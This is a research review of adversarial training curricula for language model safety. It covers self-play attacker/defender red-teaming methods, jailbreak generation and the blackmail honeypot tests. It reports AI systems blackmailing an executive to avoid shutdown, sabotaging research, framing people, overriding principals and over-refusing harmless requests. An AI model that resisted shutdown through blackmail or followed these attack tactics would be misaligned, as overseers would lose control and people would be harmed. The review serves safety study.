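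Most value training for language models consists of chats and small tasks, but developers worry most about other types of decisions. For example, a user might argue that the model should copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster, or a clever argument might lead the model to conclude that its real goal isn't the one in its instructions. One proposal is to generate many adversarial scenarios around such decisions and reward good answers directly, instead of hoping that good behavior in small tasks will carry over.

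Scenarios can vary in context, such as the length of the conversation, its details and how much the model may reason before it answers. For example, Claude's harmlessness training was varied by adding tools that the task didn't need. According to the proposal, a small proportion of unusual scenarios could be enough, which would keep the cost down.

It also describes how this could backfire. If most of a model's training rewards one goal, and a few added scenarios teach it to state another, a model that reasons well might eventually decide that the stated goal is false. The added scenarios would then have given developers false confidence. So these scenarios have to be consistent with what the rest of the training rewards, and adding more of them won't ensure that.

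### Whether varied prompts mean varied weaknesses

The most serious objection to wide search is that it measures differences between texts, while the developer wants to find different causes of bad behavior. A sycophantic chatbot might praise a business plan, a poem, a diet and a legal argument. These responses would fill four cells of a grid, and an embedding model would place them far apart, but they share one cause. A chatbot can also fail on two nearly identical questions about a medicine for different reasons, on one because it hasn't learned the dose and on the other because the user has suggested a wrong one.

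Rainbow Teaming provides direct evidence of the problem. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the filter that discards rewrites too similar to the original, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%. All 100 cells of the grid were still filled, but many held the same effective prompts, and a standard measure of overlap in wording (1 means complete overlap) rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The filter restores variety in wording, but it can't detect whether two differently worded prompts exploit the same weakness.

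Embeddings can also distort measurements of variety. In Tava's experiment, longer prompts tended to be closer together even before training, and prompts grew longer as training went on. When Tava compared only prompts of similar length, the loss of variety at the end was 28% to 32%, instead of 37% to 39%. The labels for types of disguise came from the same embedding model, and each prompt got only one, even if it combined several techniques. Nobody checked the labels by hand.

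Using a language model to judge what counts as new avoids fixed formulas, but it can make the evaluation circular. OMNI-EPIC uses a language model to choose interesting tasks, and one of its measures of progress counts the solved tasks that a language model labels interesting. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of training environments, conclude that researchers have good ways to check whether an environment works correctly but have done too little work on measuring its diversity.

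A more direct test would be to train on the failures from some cells and see whether failures in the others also decrease. If training on flattery about business plans also stops the flattery about poems, the two probably share a cause. If the flattery about poems persists, either it has a different cause or the training was too narrow to fix a shared one. Each comparison requires a training run. The results can also mislead, because a model that has only learned to refuse more often would appear to improve in every cell.

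The objection matters mainly when judging whether a search is complete. Many versions of one weakness are misleading there, because a full grid shows only that the search found a failure under every label its designers chose. They are still valuable for training, because they make it harder for the model to learn a fix that works only for business plans.

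## Training a prompt writer and a model against each other

Training a model on the failures found by a search prepares it for prompts that worked on its previous version, but, as with Rainbow Teaming, a new search can still find others that work. A developer could alternate between searching and training, but each round would still train the model on prompts found against an earlier version. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, argue that separating the two steps weakens both sides, because the prompt writer overfits to a model that is about to change and the model learns to resist outdated attacks. Their method trains the prompt writer in the same run as the model, so that it adapts as the model does.

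In their experiments, a model trained only on a fixed set of harmful prompts soon answered nearly all of them safely and then had little left to learn from them. But it was less robust on most other safety tests than a model trained against an attacker that was also learning.

### A creator and a solver

The same idea can apply to ordinary requests. *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes eva, a method developed at Google DeepMind in which a creator writes prompts and a solver, the model in training, answers them. As in the maze work, the creator aims for high regret and the solver tries to lower it.

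Nobody knows the best possible answer to an open-ended request, so eva needs a stand-in. The solver answers each prompt several times, and a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer, scores the results. The estimate is

regret ≈ best sampled reward − average sampled reward

When the solver trains in large batches on answers generated beforehand, eva subtracts the worst reward from the best, instead of subtracting the average. If four answers score 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, subtracting the average gives an estimate of 0.35, and subtracting the worst gives 0.7. Neither estimate accounts for good answers that the solver never produces.

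In each round, eva estimates the regret of every prompt in the pool and samples prompts, favoring those with high regret. A language model then rewrites the sampled prompts, making some harder and moving others to related subjects, and the solver trains on the new versions. This is close to ACCEL's method of editing high-regret mazes. Only the solver learns, because Ye and colleagues expected that training the creator directly to maximize regret could be unstable.

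Eva was tested on Gemma-2-9B with Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests on which a judge compares the model's answers with those of a reference model. After one round of DPO on 10,000 mostly human-written prompts, Gemma won 51.6% of the comparisons. A further round on eva's prompts raised this to 60.1%. With an online reinforcement learning algorithm, which trains on answers as the model generates them, Gemma won 62.4% with eva and 52.6% without it.

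The first comparison favors eva because it includes an additional round of training. The table shows what other kinds of second round achieved.

| Prompts in the second round of DPO | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|
| No second round | 51.6% |
| High-regret prompts, not rewritten | 55.3% |
| New human prompts | 59.8% |
| Rewrites of prompts chosen at random | 57.5% |
| Rewrites, favoring a small gap between best and worst reward | 52.3% |
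| Rewrites, favoring a high variance of rewards | 54.8% |
| Rewrites, favoring a low average reward | 56.7% |
| Rewrites, favoring a high average reward | 58.5% |
| Rewrites, favoring a large gap between best and average reward | 60.0% |
| Rewrites, favoring a large gap between best and worst reward | 60.1% |

Of the 8.5 points that eva gained, 5.9 came from rewriting random prompts and 2.6 from choosing prompts by estimated regret. Eva was barely better than new human prompts with this training algorithm, though it beat them by 1 to 6 points with three others. Its clearest benefit is that a developer can keep training without collecting more prompts.

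Surprisingly, variance did worse here than choosing at random, even though Rutherford and colleagues had suggested it as the way to extend learnability to graded scores. Variance and the gap between best and worst both measure how much the rewards differ, so they should favor many of the same prompts. Variance squares the differences, which may have concentrated the sample on too few prompts. Differences of a few points in this table may also be partly noise.

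Arena-Hard and the other two benchmarks in the paper measure how helpful answers are, not whether the model is honest or careful. On AlpacaEval, one of these benchmarks, the additional DPO round with eva raised the score only from 55.0% to 55.4%. Over successive rounds, the creator's prompts moved toward mathematics and coding, and the solver improved most in those areas and in reasoning. A reward model that scores general quality thus does not specifically steer the creator toward prompts that expose bad dispositions. The reward model also stays fixed while the prompts change, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the new prompts may be unlike those it can score reliably.

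### One model as attacker and defender

Liu and colleagues apply the contest to safety with Self-RedTeam, a method in which a single language model plays both attacker and defender. As the attacker, it rewrites a seed prompt to make the defender respond badly. It then answers the rewritten prompt as the defender. In each role, the model reasons before it writes, without seeing its reasoning from the other role.

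The theory behind the method describes a zero-sum game:

min over π_A of max over π_D of E[ r(x, y) ]

An attacker policy writes a prompt, a defender policy answers it, and a reward model scores the pair. An unsafe answer scores −1, and a safe answer scores between 0 and 1. By the theorem, if the two policies reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every possible prompt safely, including prompts the attacker never uses.

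The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the defender would give an unsafe answer to some prompt x₀. An attacker that always sent x₀ would give the defender a score of −1. At equilibrium the attacker has no better option than its current policy, so the defender's score must already be −1. But the defender could raise its score to 0 by refusing every request, since a plain refusal is safe and scores 0. At an equilibrium the defender cannot do better by switching, so no such prompt exists.

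The proof depends on that zero. If the reward model scored a useless refusal as low as a dangerous answer, the defender would gain nothing by switching, and the contradiction would disappear. Liu and colleagues consider the assumption realistic because most reward models for safety training rate both harm and helpfulness. However, the theorem guarantees only safety, since a model that refuses everything also satisfies its conclusion.

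The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same answer to a given prompt, whereas language models usually sample their answers. Suppose a request has a helpful, safe answer worth 0.5, and the defender gives it two-thirds of the time and an unsafe answer worth −1 otherwise. Its average score is 2/3 × 0.5 − 1/3 × 1 = 0. If the attacker is already sending prompts on which no answer scores above 0, it has no reason to switch to this one. The defender loses nothing by behaving badly on a prompt it never receives. The two policies can therefore be at equilibrium even though the defender would answer this request unsafely a third of the time.

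Liu and colleagues stress that the theorem describes an equilibrium and does not show that training reaches one. "Safe" means only that the reward model rates the answer as safe.

### Why the attacker needs harmless requests

Half of the 26,000 seed prompts are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a request for a program that reads public government files. Without them, the defender could win by refusing everything. The attacker rewrites half the seeds of each kind, and the defender also trains on the rest unchanged. When the attacker rewrites a harmless seed, it makes the request look more suspicious and wins if the defender refuses.

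A classifier labels each exchange by whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender's main reward has two parts, one for avoiding harm and one for refusing only when it should, and the attacker's main reward is the negative of the defender's.

Suppose each part is worth 1 point. The defender then earns 2 points for refusing a harmful request and loses 2 for complying with it. It earns 2 for answering a harmless request safely, but 0 for refusing it. A response that turns down a harmful request but offers safe, related help also earns 0 if the classifier doesn't count it as a refusal, so this reward can favor a flat refusal over a more thoughtful response.

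The attacker gets a separate bonus for keeping harmful seeds harmful and harmless seeds harmless. Otherwise it could turn harmless requests into harmful ones, and the defender would see too few requests it should help with. This bonus and another for using the correct format are not part of the zero-sum game. Liu and colleagues interpret them as approximate limits on which policies the players may use.

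### What the contest achieved

They trained five models and evaluated them on 14 safety benchmarks, 11 with fixed prompts and 3 with attack methods that adapt to the model. The table gives results for two sets of WildJailbreak prompts, one harmful and one harmless. The seeds came from other parts of WildJailbreak.

| Model | Harmful prompts that worked, before and after | Harmless prompts answered, before and after |
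|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6%, 53.9% | 99.2%, 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4%, 48.9% | 99.2%, 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2%, 37.2% | 99.2%, 96.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5%, 21.4% | 98.4%, 93.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safeguards removed | 99.1%, 24.0% | 99.2%, 80.6% |

These are large improvements, but all five models are still far from the theorem's ideal. The three adaptive attack methods succeeded 31% less often on average, in relative terms. The multi-turn method still succeeded against the 7B model in 80% of cases, down from 88%. Self-RedTeam may have helped less against this method because it trains on single exchanges.

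Liu and colleagues checked whether the model had only learned to score well on the classifier used in training. They trained another version with a different classifier and kept the original one for evaluation. That version did slightly better on most measures, which is good evidence that the improvement doesn't depend on the flaws of one classifier.

The best test of whether the contest itself helps is to compare self-play with training only the defender on fixed prompts. With the 14B model, 50.5% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts worked after defender-only training and 37.2% after self-play. On another set of jailbreak prompts, the two methods were about equal, at 10.4% and 10.6%.

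Both of these versions include extra fine-tuning to preserve conversational quality. Without it, self-play reduced the 14B model's AlpacaEval score from 36.9% to 21.0%. Defender-only training caused a similar drop, to 22.5%, so self-play itself was not the cause. A self-play version without hidden reasoning scored 37.7%, which suggests that teaching the model the new reasoning format caused the drop. But without hidden reasoning, Llama refused nearly half of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts.

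Before adversarial training began, Liu and colleagues had the models generate 30,000 answers to ordinary requests. They then fine-tuned the models on these answers alongside the adversarial training. This raised the 14B model's AlpacaEval score to 38.1% but lost some of the safety gain. With the fine-tuning, 37.2% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts worked, compared with 27.2% without it.

### Whether a moving target keeps attacks varied

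Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker against a defender that never changed. Its prompts became less varied, much like those in Tava's experiment, until 86% of them used the same tactic, whatever the seed. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the prompts, and the attacks were 17.8% more varied by an embedding-based measure. A plausible explanation is that the attacker gets less reward for repeating a tactic once the defender learns to resist it.

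Training against a changing defender doesn't always keep attacks varied, though. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train separate attackers and defenders in alternation, and the attacks still collapsed into a few types. Two methods for varying the attacker's wording did little to restore a variety of strategies. The researchers suspect this lack of variety is why their defenders did worse on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

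A more direct remedy is to reward variety. *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2024; later presented at EMNLP 2025) also trains two separate models in turn. The attacker is rewarded for lowering the defender's safety score and for writing prompts that differ from its earlier ones in wording and meaning. The table shows how often three sets of harmful prompts worked on the defender.

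| Training | Anthropic red-teaming set | BeaverTails | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 10.9% | 8.3% | 24.1% |
| Contest | 9.3% | 7.8% | 21.9% |
| Contest with a reward for variety | 4.5% | 3.4% | 14.4% |

Training the attacker and defender against each other helped only slightly on its own, and most of the improvement came after adding the reward for variety. This fits the paper's theory that, without such a reward, the attacker's best strategy at equilibrium is to keep sending the single prompt that the defender handles worst.

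Zheng and colleagues prove that an idealized version of their method approaches an equilibrium. The remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The proof assumes that each side solves its part exactly in every round. It applies to the average of all the policies produced during training, whereas the method used in the experiments keeps the last policy.

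Ye and colleagues object that an attacker trained only to lower the defender's reward may produce prompts the defender can't learn from, as happened with impossible mazes. As in Rainbow Teaming, this is less of a concern for harmful requests than for factual questions.

### Separate models and a different kind of judge

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, dispute two of Self-RedTeam's main choices. They argue that the attacker and defender should be separate models, because a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is itself an unsafe defender. They also reject the zero-sum reward because, in their setting, an attacker whose preferences were the reverse of the defender's could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal.

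In their method, AdvGame, the attacker instead tries to trick the defender into complying with a harmful request or declining a harmless one. The defender's ideal response to a harmful request is a "deflection", which offers safe information on a related subject. As in Rainbow Teaming, the judge compares two responses instead of scoring each one.

On the 7B Qwen model, AdvGame reduced the success rate of harmful WildJailbreak prompts from 69.6% to 8.5%, while Self-RedTeam reduced it to 41.1%. AdvGame's results were less favorable on Llama, where it lowered the success rate from 58.6% to 6.4% but also reduced the share of harmless prompts the model answered from 98.8% to 69.9%. Paulus and colleagues also trained a Llama model with Self-RedTeam's public code, and it answered 72.8% of the harmless prompts, far below the 93.6% that Liu and colleagues report. Different judges or versions of the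 code may explain the discrepancy.

The AdvGame paper removes parts of the method one at a time to test which ones matter, and reports the success rate of harmful prompts on the Qwen model for each version.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Attacker doesn't learn to attack | 5.1% | 16.6% |
| Judge scores answers one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% |
| No averaging over recent versions of the models | 19.9% | 49.5% |

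With the averaging in the last row, a smoothed version of each model, which changes more slowly than the model itself, writes the training prompts and answers. Removing the averaging did far more damage than stopping the attacker from improving, and so did replacing the pairwise judge. AdvGame's advantage over earlier methods therefore probably comes largely from better feedback and steadier training, and only partly from training the two models against each other.

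Training can also fail because one side is too weak. When Bullwinkel and colleagues started both models without preparation, the defender dominated, since resisting clumsy attacks is easier than inventing good ones. The defender had little to learn from these attacks, so the researchers trained the attacker first. Using a larger attacker also made the defender safer. After training against a 14B attacker, the defender gave in to 21.2% of harmful WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 31.7% after training against a 7B one. But it also answered fewer of the harmless prompts, 88.8% instead of 95.6%.

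### A partner instead of an opponent

The second model can also help with the answers. *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes WaltzRL, a method developed at Meta in which a conversation model drafts an answer and a feedback model suggests how to improve it. WaltzRL takes its prompts from existing collections, so it does not generate a curriculum. It addresses the problem of finding a better answer when the model's own attempts are all bad.

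The feedback model's main reward is

reward = score of the revised answer − score of the first answer

An answer scores 1 if it is safe and not a needless refusal, and 0 otherwise. Advice gets a reward of 1 if it turns a bad answer into a good one and -1 if it does the reverse. The feedback model gets this reward only if it also correctly labeled the first answer as unsafe, needlessly refusing or satisfactory.

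With Llama 3.1 8B in both roles, training both the conversation model and the feedback model cut unsafe answers to harmful WildJailbreak prompts from 39.0% to 4.6%, and refusals on a difficult set of harmless requests from 45.3% to 9.9%. Reinforcement learning on the conversation model alone lowered the rates to 13.2% and 11.9%. Training only the feedback model lowered them to 8.1% and 22.4%, so training both was better, especially for avoiding needless refusals.

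Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the feedback with a standard sentence that correctly labeled the untrained model's answer as unsafe or a needless refusal. The model still refused 28.2% of the harmless requests, and it did better with specific reasons and suggestions. Using the feedback model means developers have to run both models after deployment, though it intervened on only 6.7% of general requests.

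In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) search within the model's response, rather than over prompts, for the point from which the model is most likely to continue harmfully, and train it to recover from there.

### How far harm and refusal can stand in for other dispositions

Apart from eva, these methods focus on whether a model helps with harmful requests and whether it refuses when it shouldn't. Some later variants are even narrower. For example, the judge in *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) scores responses from 1 to 5 by how seriously they violate a safety policy. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) notes that balancing even two goals, safety and usefulness, remains difficult.

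There is a little evidence on whether such training also affects honesty. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, WaltzRL left Llama's score at 37.0%. The two defenders that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained scored 51.2% and 50.8%, compared with 51.5% before training. Safety improved greatly in these cases, while TruthfulQA scores barely changed. But the test depends partly on what a model knows, and it doesn't measure whether a model gives in to a user who disagrees.

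Harmful requests suit this kind of training unusually well because developers can label the seed prompts as harmful or harmless in advance, classifiers can recognize a refusal, and refusing is always a safe option. The proof by Liu and colleagues requires such a safe option. A model trained against sycophancy has no equally good fallback. It could avoid flattering anyone by never giving an opinion on a business plan, and the same proof would apply if the judge scored this as 0 and flattery as −1. But a user with a hopeless plan would not get the warning they needed.

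A contest over flattery would also need an equivalent of the harmless seeds, with some users who are right and some plans that are good. Otherwise, the defender could win by criticizing everything. The attacker could then vary how confident, upset or hopeful the user seems without changing the facts. The judge would have to identify which plans are good and check that a rewrite had not turned a bad plan into a good one. This is feasible for questions with known answers. For business plans and personal decisions, the judge may have no more information than the defender, and the attacker would soon learn to write prompts that exploit the judge's mistakes.

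## Teaching principles instead of training on failures

The approaches described so far choose scenarios by how the model performs on them, mostly those it handles badly. The best evidence against targeting failures this way comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who trained Claude on thousands of scenarios modeled on a known failure. The failure nearly disappeared from the tests that had revealed it, but the model did no better in a broader audit. Training on a much smaller set of conversations about a different kind of situation worked as well on the original tests and better in the audit.

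### Training on scenarios built like the test

The failure was blackmail by Claude 4 models in a fictional company. In the experiments behind Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a model reads and sends email for the company. It learns from the messages that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each used the affair to threaten him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

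The researchers had deliberately removed the model's honest options. For example, the emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that the rest of the board could not be reached. The model behaved well when nothing threatened it and its goal did not conflict with the company's.

Tests like this are called honeypots because they offer a tempting chance to misbehave. Kutasov and colleagues used three, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

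The researchers tried training on situations much like the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal could achieve it unethically, for instance by sabotaging a competing AI. The model responded to them, and a judge removed the transcripts in which it misbehaved. The researchers then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts, or 30 million tokens (word fragments), but the rate of misbehavior fell only to 15%.

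Better answers helped far more. The researchers generated new ones with a system prompt that told the model, for example, to be open about its uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans. They removed this prompt before training so the model would learn to answer this way without it. In the new answers, the model still declined to misbehave, but it more often discussed the ethics of the situation instead of ignoring the opportunity. The best version of this data lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

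However, training on these scenarios did not improve results on Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, a wider audit held out from training. Released models showed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of fix risky because the test no longer reveals the underlying problem, most of which remains.

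### Giving advice on someone else's dilemma

In the alternative data, called "difficult advice", the user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. The user has a reasonable goal and could reach it by breaking a norm or getting around oversight.

In one example, a security architect for a power grid needs human approval for any defensive measure that might affect more than 10% of the network. Attacks now move faster than the analysts, so the architect asks whether to raise the limit for automated responses to 20% or 25%. Claude asks what went wrong when an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers and suggests automating only the measures that are easy to reverse, but it declines to pick a number. The scenario involves no threat to the AI and gives it no tools to misuse.

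Claude generated this data in six steps:

1. Split the constitution into short sections.
2. Invent scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem with fairly high stakes.
3. Draft the user's prompt.
4. Review and improve the prompt, for instance by making it sound more like a real person.
5. Answer it, with a temporary system prompt that encourages answers in line with the constitution.
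6. Review the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrite the answer to follow that section as closely as possible.

Training on 3 million tokens of this data reduced misbehavior on the honeypots as much as training on 85 million tokens of imitation honeypots. In an older version of the automated audit, the model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behavior, ahead of the models trained on the smaller and larger honeypot sets.

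The researchers then removed one step at a time from the pipeline. Without the prompt revision in step 4, the rate of misbehavior was 2%, within the margin of error of the full pipeline's result. Without the rewritten answers in step 6, it was 19%, hardly better than before training. Almost all of the benefit therefore depended on the quality of the answers, and moving the scenarios away from the failure achieved little by itself.

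Kutasov and colleagues think the data works because it teaches ethical reasoning as well as correct choices. This reasoning is in the explanation the model gives the user, since the researchers had turned off its hidden reasoning for this data.

Some support comes from outside Anthropic. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* adapts the pipeline to Gemini 3 Flash. Training on the advice conversations improved results on four safety tests that differed from the training data, though some gains were small. One test was a version of the agentic misalignment scenarios, and another used an auditor that adjusted its pressure on the model over five turns.

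Good examples could still teach a bad habit. In an early version, the Gemini team included many conversations in which the model sensibly asked for clarification, and the model learned to do so even when the user wanted to know what 1+1 is. Each example looked reasonable, so the problem was visible only across the whole dataset.

### Constitution documents, stories and varied environments

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the blackmail comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Where safety training gives it little guidance, the model may treat a honeypot as the start of a dramatic story and act as AIs do in science fiction. Consistent with this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a sabotage test when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

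They therefore tried to change how a model expects AIs to behave. After pretraining, they trained models on synthetic documents, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts about Claude's constitution, and on fiction in which an AI behaves well. The texts were not about blackmail or the other honeypots. Training on a large set of them reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Some of the stories also described a character's reasons and emotions, for example while it set boundaries or handled self-criticism. Adding about 12,000 of these to the other documents cut misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological content was necessary or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

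A model could also memorize such documents without acting on them. Models that had learned the constitution better tended to blackmail less. But they gave different answers when asked about Claude's beliefs and about their own, so they had not fully adopted the character the documents describe.

The improvement lasted through later training. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small model, three of them with constitution documents, then trained each for harmlessness with reinforcement learning. The versions that behaved better before this training still behaved better after it.

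Adding the environments with unused tools and varied system prompts made honeypot scores improve slightly but significantly faster. The benefits of documents, better answers and varied environments added up, so a developer can combine them.

### Model spec midtraining

A related method is meant to influence what a model learns from a given set of examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model is trained on synthetic documents that discuss how it should behave and why. The model is then fine-tuned on ordinary example conversations.

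A small demonstration used two copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Each was first trained on documents explaining a preference for certain cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie, but the first copy's documents attributed the preference to affordability and the second's to loyalty to America. Both copies were then trained on identical conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy favored cheaper options in areas such as art and transportation, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

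Like the mazes where the cheese is always in the corner, these conversations fit two different goals. An adversarial curriculum would look for situations where the two goals lead to different behavior, whereas model spec midtraining leaves the examples ambiguous and tries to get the model to adopt the intended explanation.

For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues wrote a specification about self-preservation and why good ends don't justify harmful means. They taught it to two Qwen models, then fine-tuned the models on single-turn conversations.

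| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on answers with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining and fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The figures are average rates of misbehavior in agentic misalignment tests. Midtraining also let the models reach a given result with 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples. But with enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3's misbehavior rate came close to zero without midtraining, so midtraining may matter less when a developer has plenty of good examples.

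The method normally starts from a model that has not yet learned to chat. The agentic tests instead used models already trained to chat, to see whether the method could improve production models, according to a comment by one of the researchers on the forum version of *Model Spec Midtraining*.

Li and colleagues also compared three specifications with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another added the reasons for them, and a third added more detailed subrules. Both additions reduced misbehavior, but reasons did more to stop a model from reinterpreting its rules to justify harm. On Qwen2.5, the rate of this fault fell from 20% to 2% with reasons and to 12% with subrules.

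### Whether principles survive conflicting training

These results come from training in which nothing rewarded the model for acting against its principles. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a small part of the later training does reward this. The models in the study assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world, either by following a charter of fair rules or by choosing the cheapest crews.

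One model was trained on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew led to the same choice. When the two principles later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training but replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with cases in which the cheapest crew was chosen against the charter. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time, though in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as much as before.

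This world is much simpler than real value training, and most of the results come from one run per condition. Still, a few examples that separated the two motives had more effect than a huge amount of explanation. That supports searching for such situations, as the regret-based methods do in mazes, provided that the judge rewards the right motive.

Baines and colleagues also left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples. Reading about the charter raised the larger model's compliance with these clauses from 19% to 53%, and a smaller model's from 26% to 37%. The principles carried over to behavior that the fine-tuning examples didn't demonstrate, but not reliably.

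Reinforcement learning can also reward the opposite of what a constitution requires. *It's Just a Small Weapon* rewarded models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. After 60 training steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests. Versions that had learned a constitution did so 60% of the time, but by step 120 they did so as often as the original. In 92% of those harmful answers, the model reasoned that its rules did not apply.

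Explaining the constitution's rules made little difference. But the comparison was a weak test of whether good reasons help, because the explanation for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. A model might hold more firmly to reasons that concern the people it could hurt.

Training on documents alone also gave disappointing results in a more realistic pipeline. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports training a model similar to o4-mini on 340 million tokens of scenarios in which AIs choose well. After the model had learned mathematical reasoning and coding, it scored about the same on average in agentic safety tests as a model trained without these documents and one trained on stories of AIs behaving badly. The experiment deliberately left out safety training, so it did not test the combination that worked for Li and colleagues.

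Reinforcement learning can also produce broad improvement. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction in realistic conversations, without training on documents beforehand. These conversations made up a small part of the training. The model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 other benchmarks, including tests of deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). A model rewarded for these traits only in conversations about health also improved on other subjects.

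Each conversation tested a trait under pressure, uncertainty or competing incentives, so difficult scenarios can improve behavior well beyond the situations they describe. These scenarios probably differed from the imitation honeypots by covering many traits and subjects rather than repeating one kind of temptation.

### How much this counts against adversarial curricula

Kutasov and colleagues generated the imitation honeypots in bulk and did not select them by regret or learnability, so they did not test an adaptive curriculum. Scenarios in which the model misbehaved every time never reached training, because the judge removed all its answers, while scenarios the model already handled perfectly always passed the filter. A regret-based method would have favored the scenarios the model failed, so the fall from 22% to only 15% is weak evidence against choosing scenarios by regret.

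Training on the larger honeypot set almost eliminated the target behavior but did not improve results on the wider audit, which is a more serious problem for adversarial curricula. An adaptive method that could write only honeypots would probably have the same result, because once the model resisted them all, no regret would remain to guide the search. A method that could also vary the kind of situation might go on to find the failures in the audit. Nobody has yet compared the two methods on this problem.

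The advice data differed from the honeypots in its answers as well as its scenarios. Claude had rewritten every piece of advice to follow the constitution, and the 19% result without this step shows how much the rewriting mattered. Honeypots with equally careful answers might have led to better audit results. A developer could use such answers in an adversarial curriculum.

The audit is also better evidence than the honeypot scores, because Kutasov and colleagues used the honeypots to compare many versions of their datasets, which favors data that happens to suit those tests. They did this mainly with small and medium-sized Claude models, and caution that other developers may get different results.

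They still consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as a weakness to one particular jailbreak. Training against measured failures can also generalize. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, where automated researchers trained models against several benchmarks at once.

The pipeline for the advice data started from a summary of the worrying behavior, a willingness to take extreme action to advance the model's own interests. Claude used this summary to pick relevant principles from the constitution, then wrote scenarios about them. Without the audit that found the blackmail, the researchers would not have known to emphasize those principles, so their method still depends on a search for failing scenarios even though it doesn't train on them.

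Teaching principles also does not replace sound rewards. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect it to stop a model from learning to exploit flawed tasks if training rewards doing so.

The original tests now reveal little more. Kutasov and colleagues report that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. In a small replication, *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found that four recent models from several companies all refused to blackmail anyone or leak secrets, and suggested that the published scenarios had become too familiar. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) searched more widely and found new failures in simulated workplaces, including cases where Claude models released after the fix overrode the people they worked for.

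## What adaptive curricula do to the agents they train

Kutasov and colleagues wrote their training scenarios in advance. An adaptive curriculum changes its scenarios as the model learns, so each update to the model affects what it trains on next. This feedback can cause problems even when every score is correct. Researchers have found several such problems in mazes, driving games and simulated robots, and each has a plausible counterpart in conversation.

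### Levels on which the agent can't improve

A regret-maximizing adversary picks the level with the largest regret, whether or not training can reduce it. Beukman and colleagues call the result regret stagnation and illustrate it with two kinds of maze. In a T-shaped maze, the agent must turn left or right with no information about where the goal is. The correct turn scores 1 and the wrong one −1. In an ordinary maze, reaching the goal scores at most 0.9 and failing scores 0.

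Suppose the agent turns left with probability q. Its average return is 2q − 1 if the goal is on the left and 1 − 2q if it is on the right. The best possible return is 1 in both cases, so the regrets are 2 − 2q and 2q. The larger regret is smallest at q = 0.5, where both equal 1. Failing an ordinary maze gives a regret of at most 0.9, so an agent that guesses in the T-mazes already has a minimax regret policy, even if it has learned nothing about ordinary mazes. The adversary keeps choosing T-mazes because their regret is higher, and the agent stops learning.

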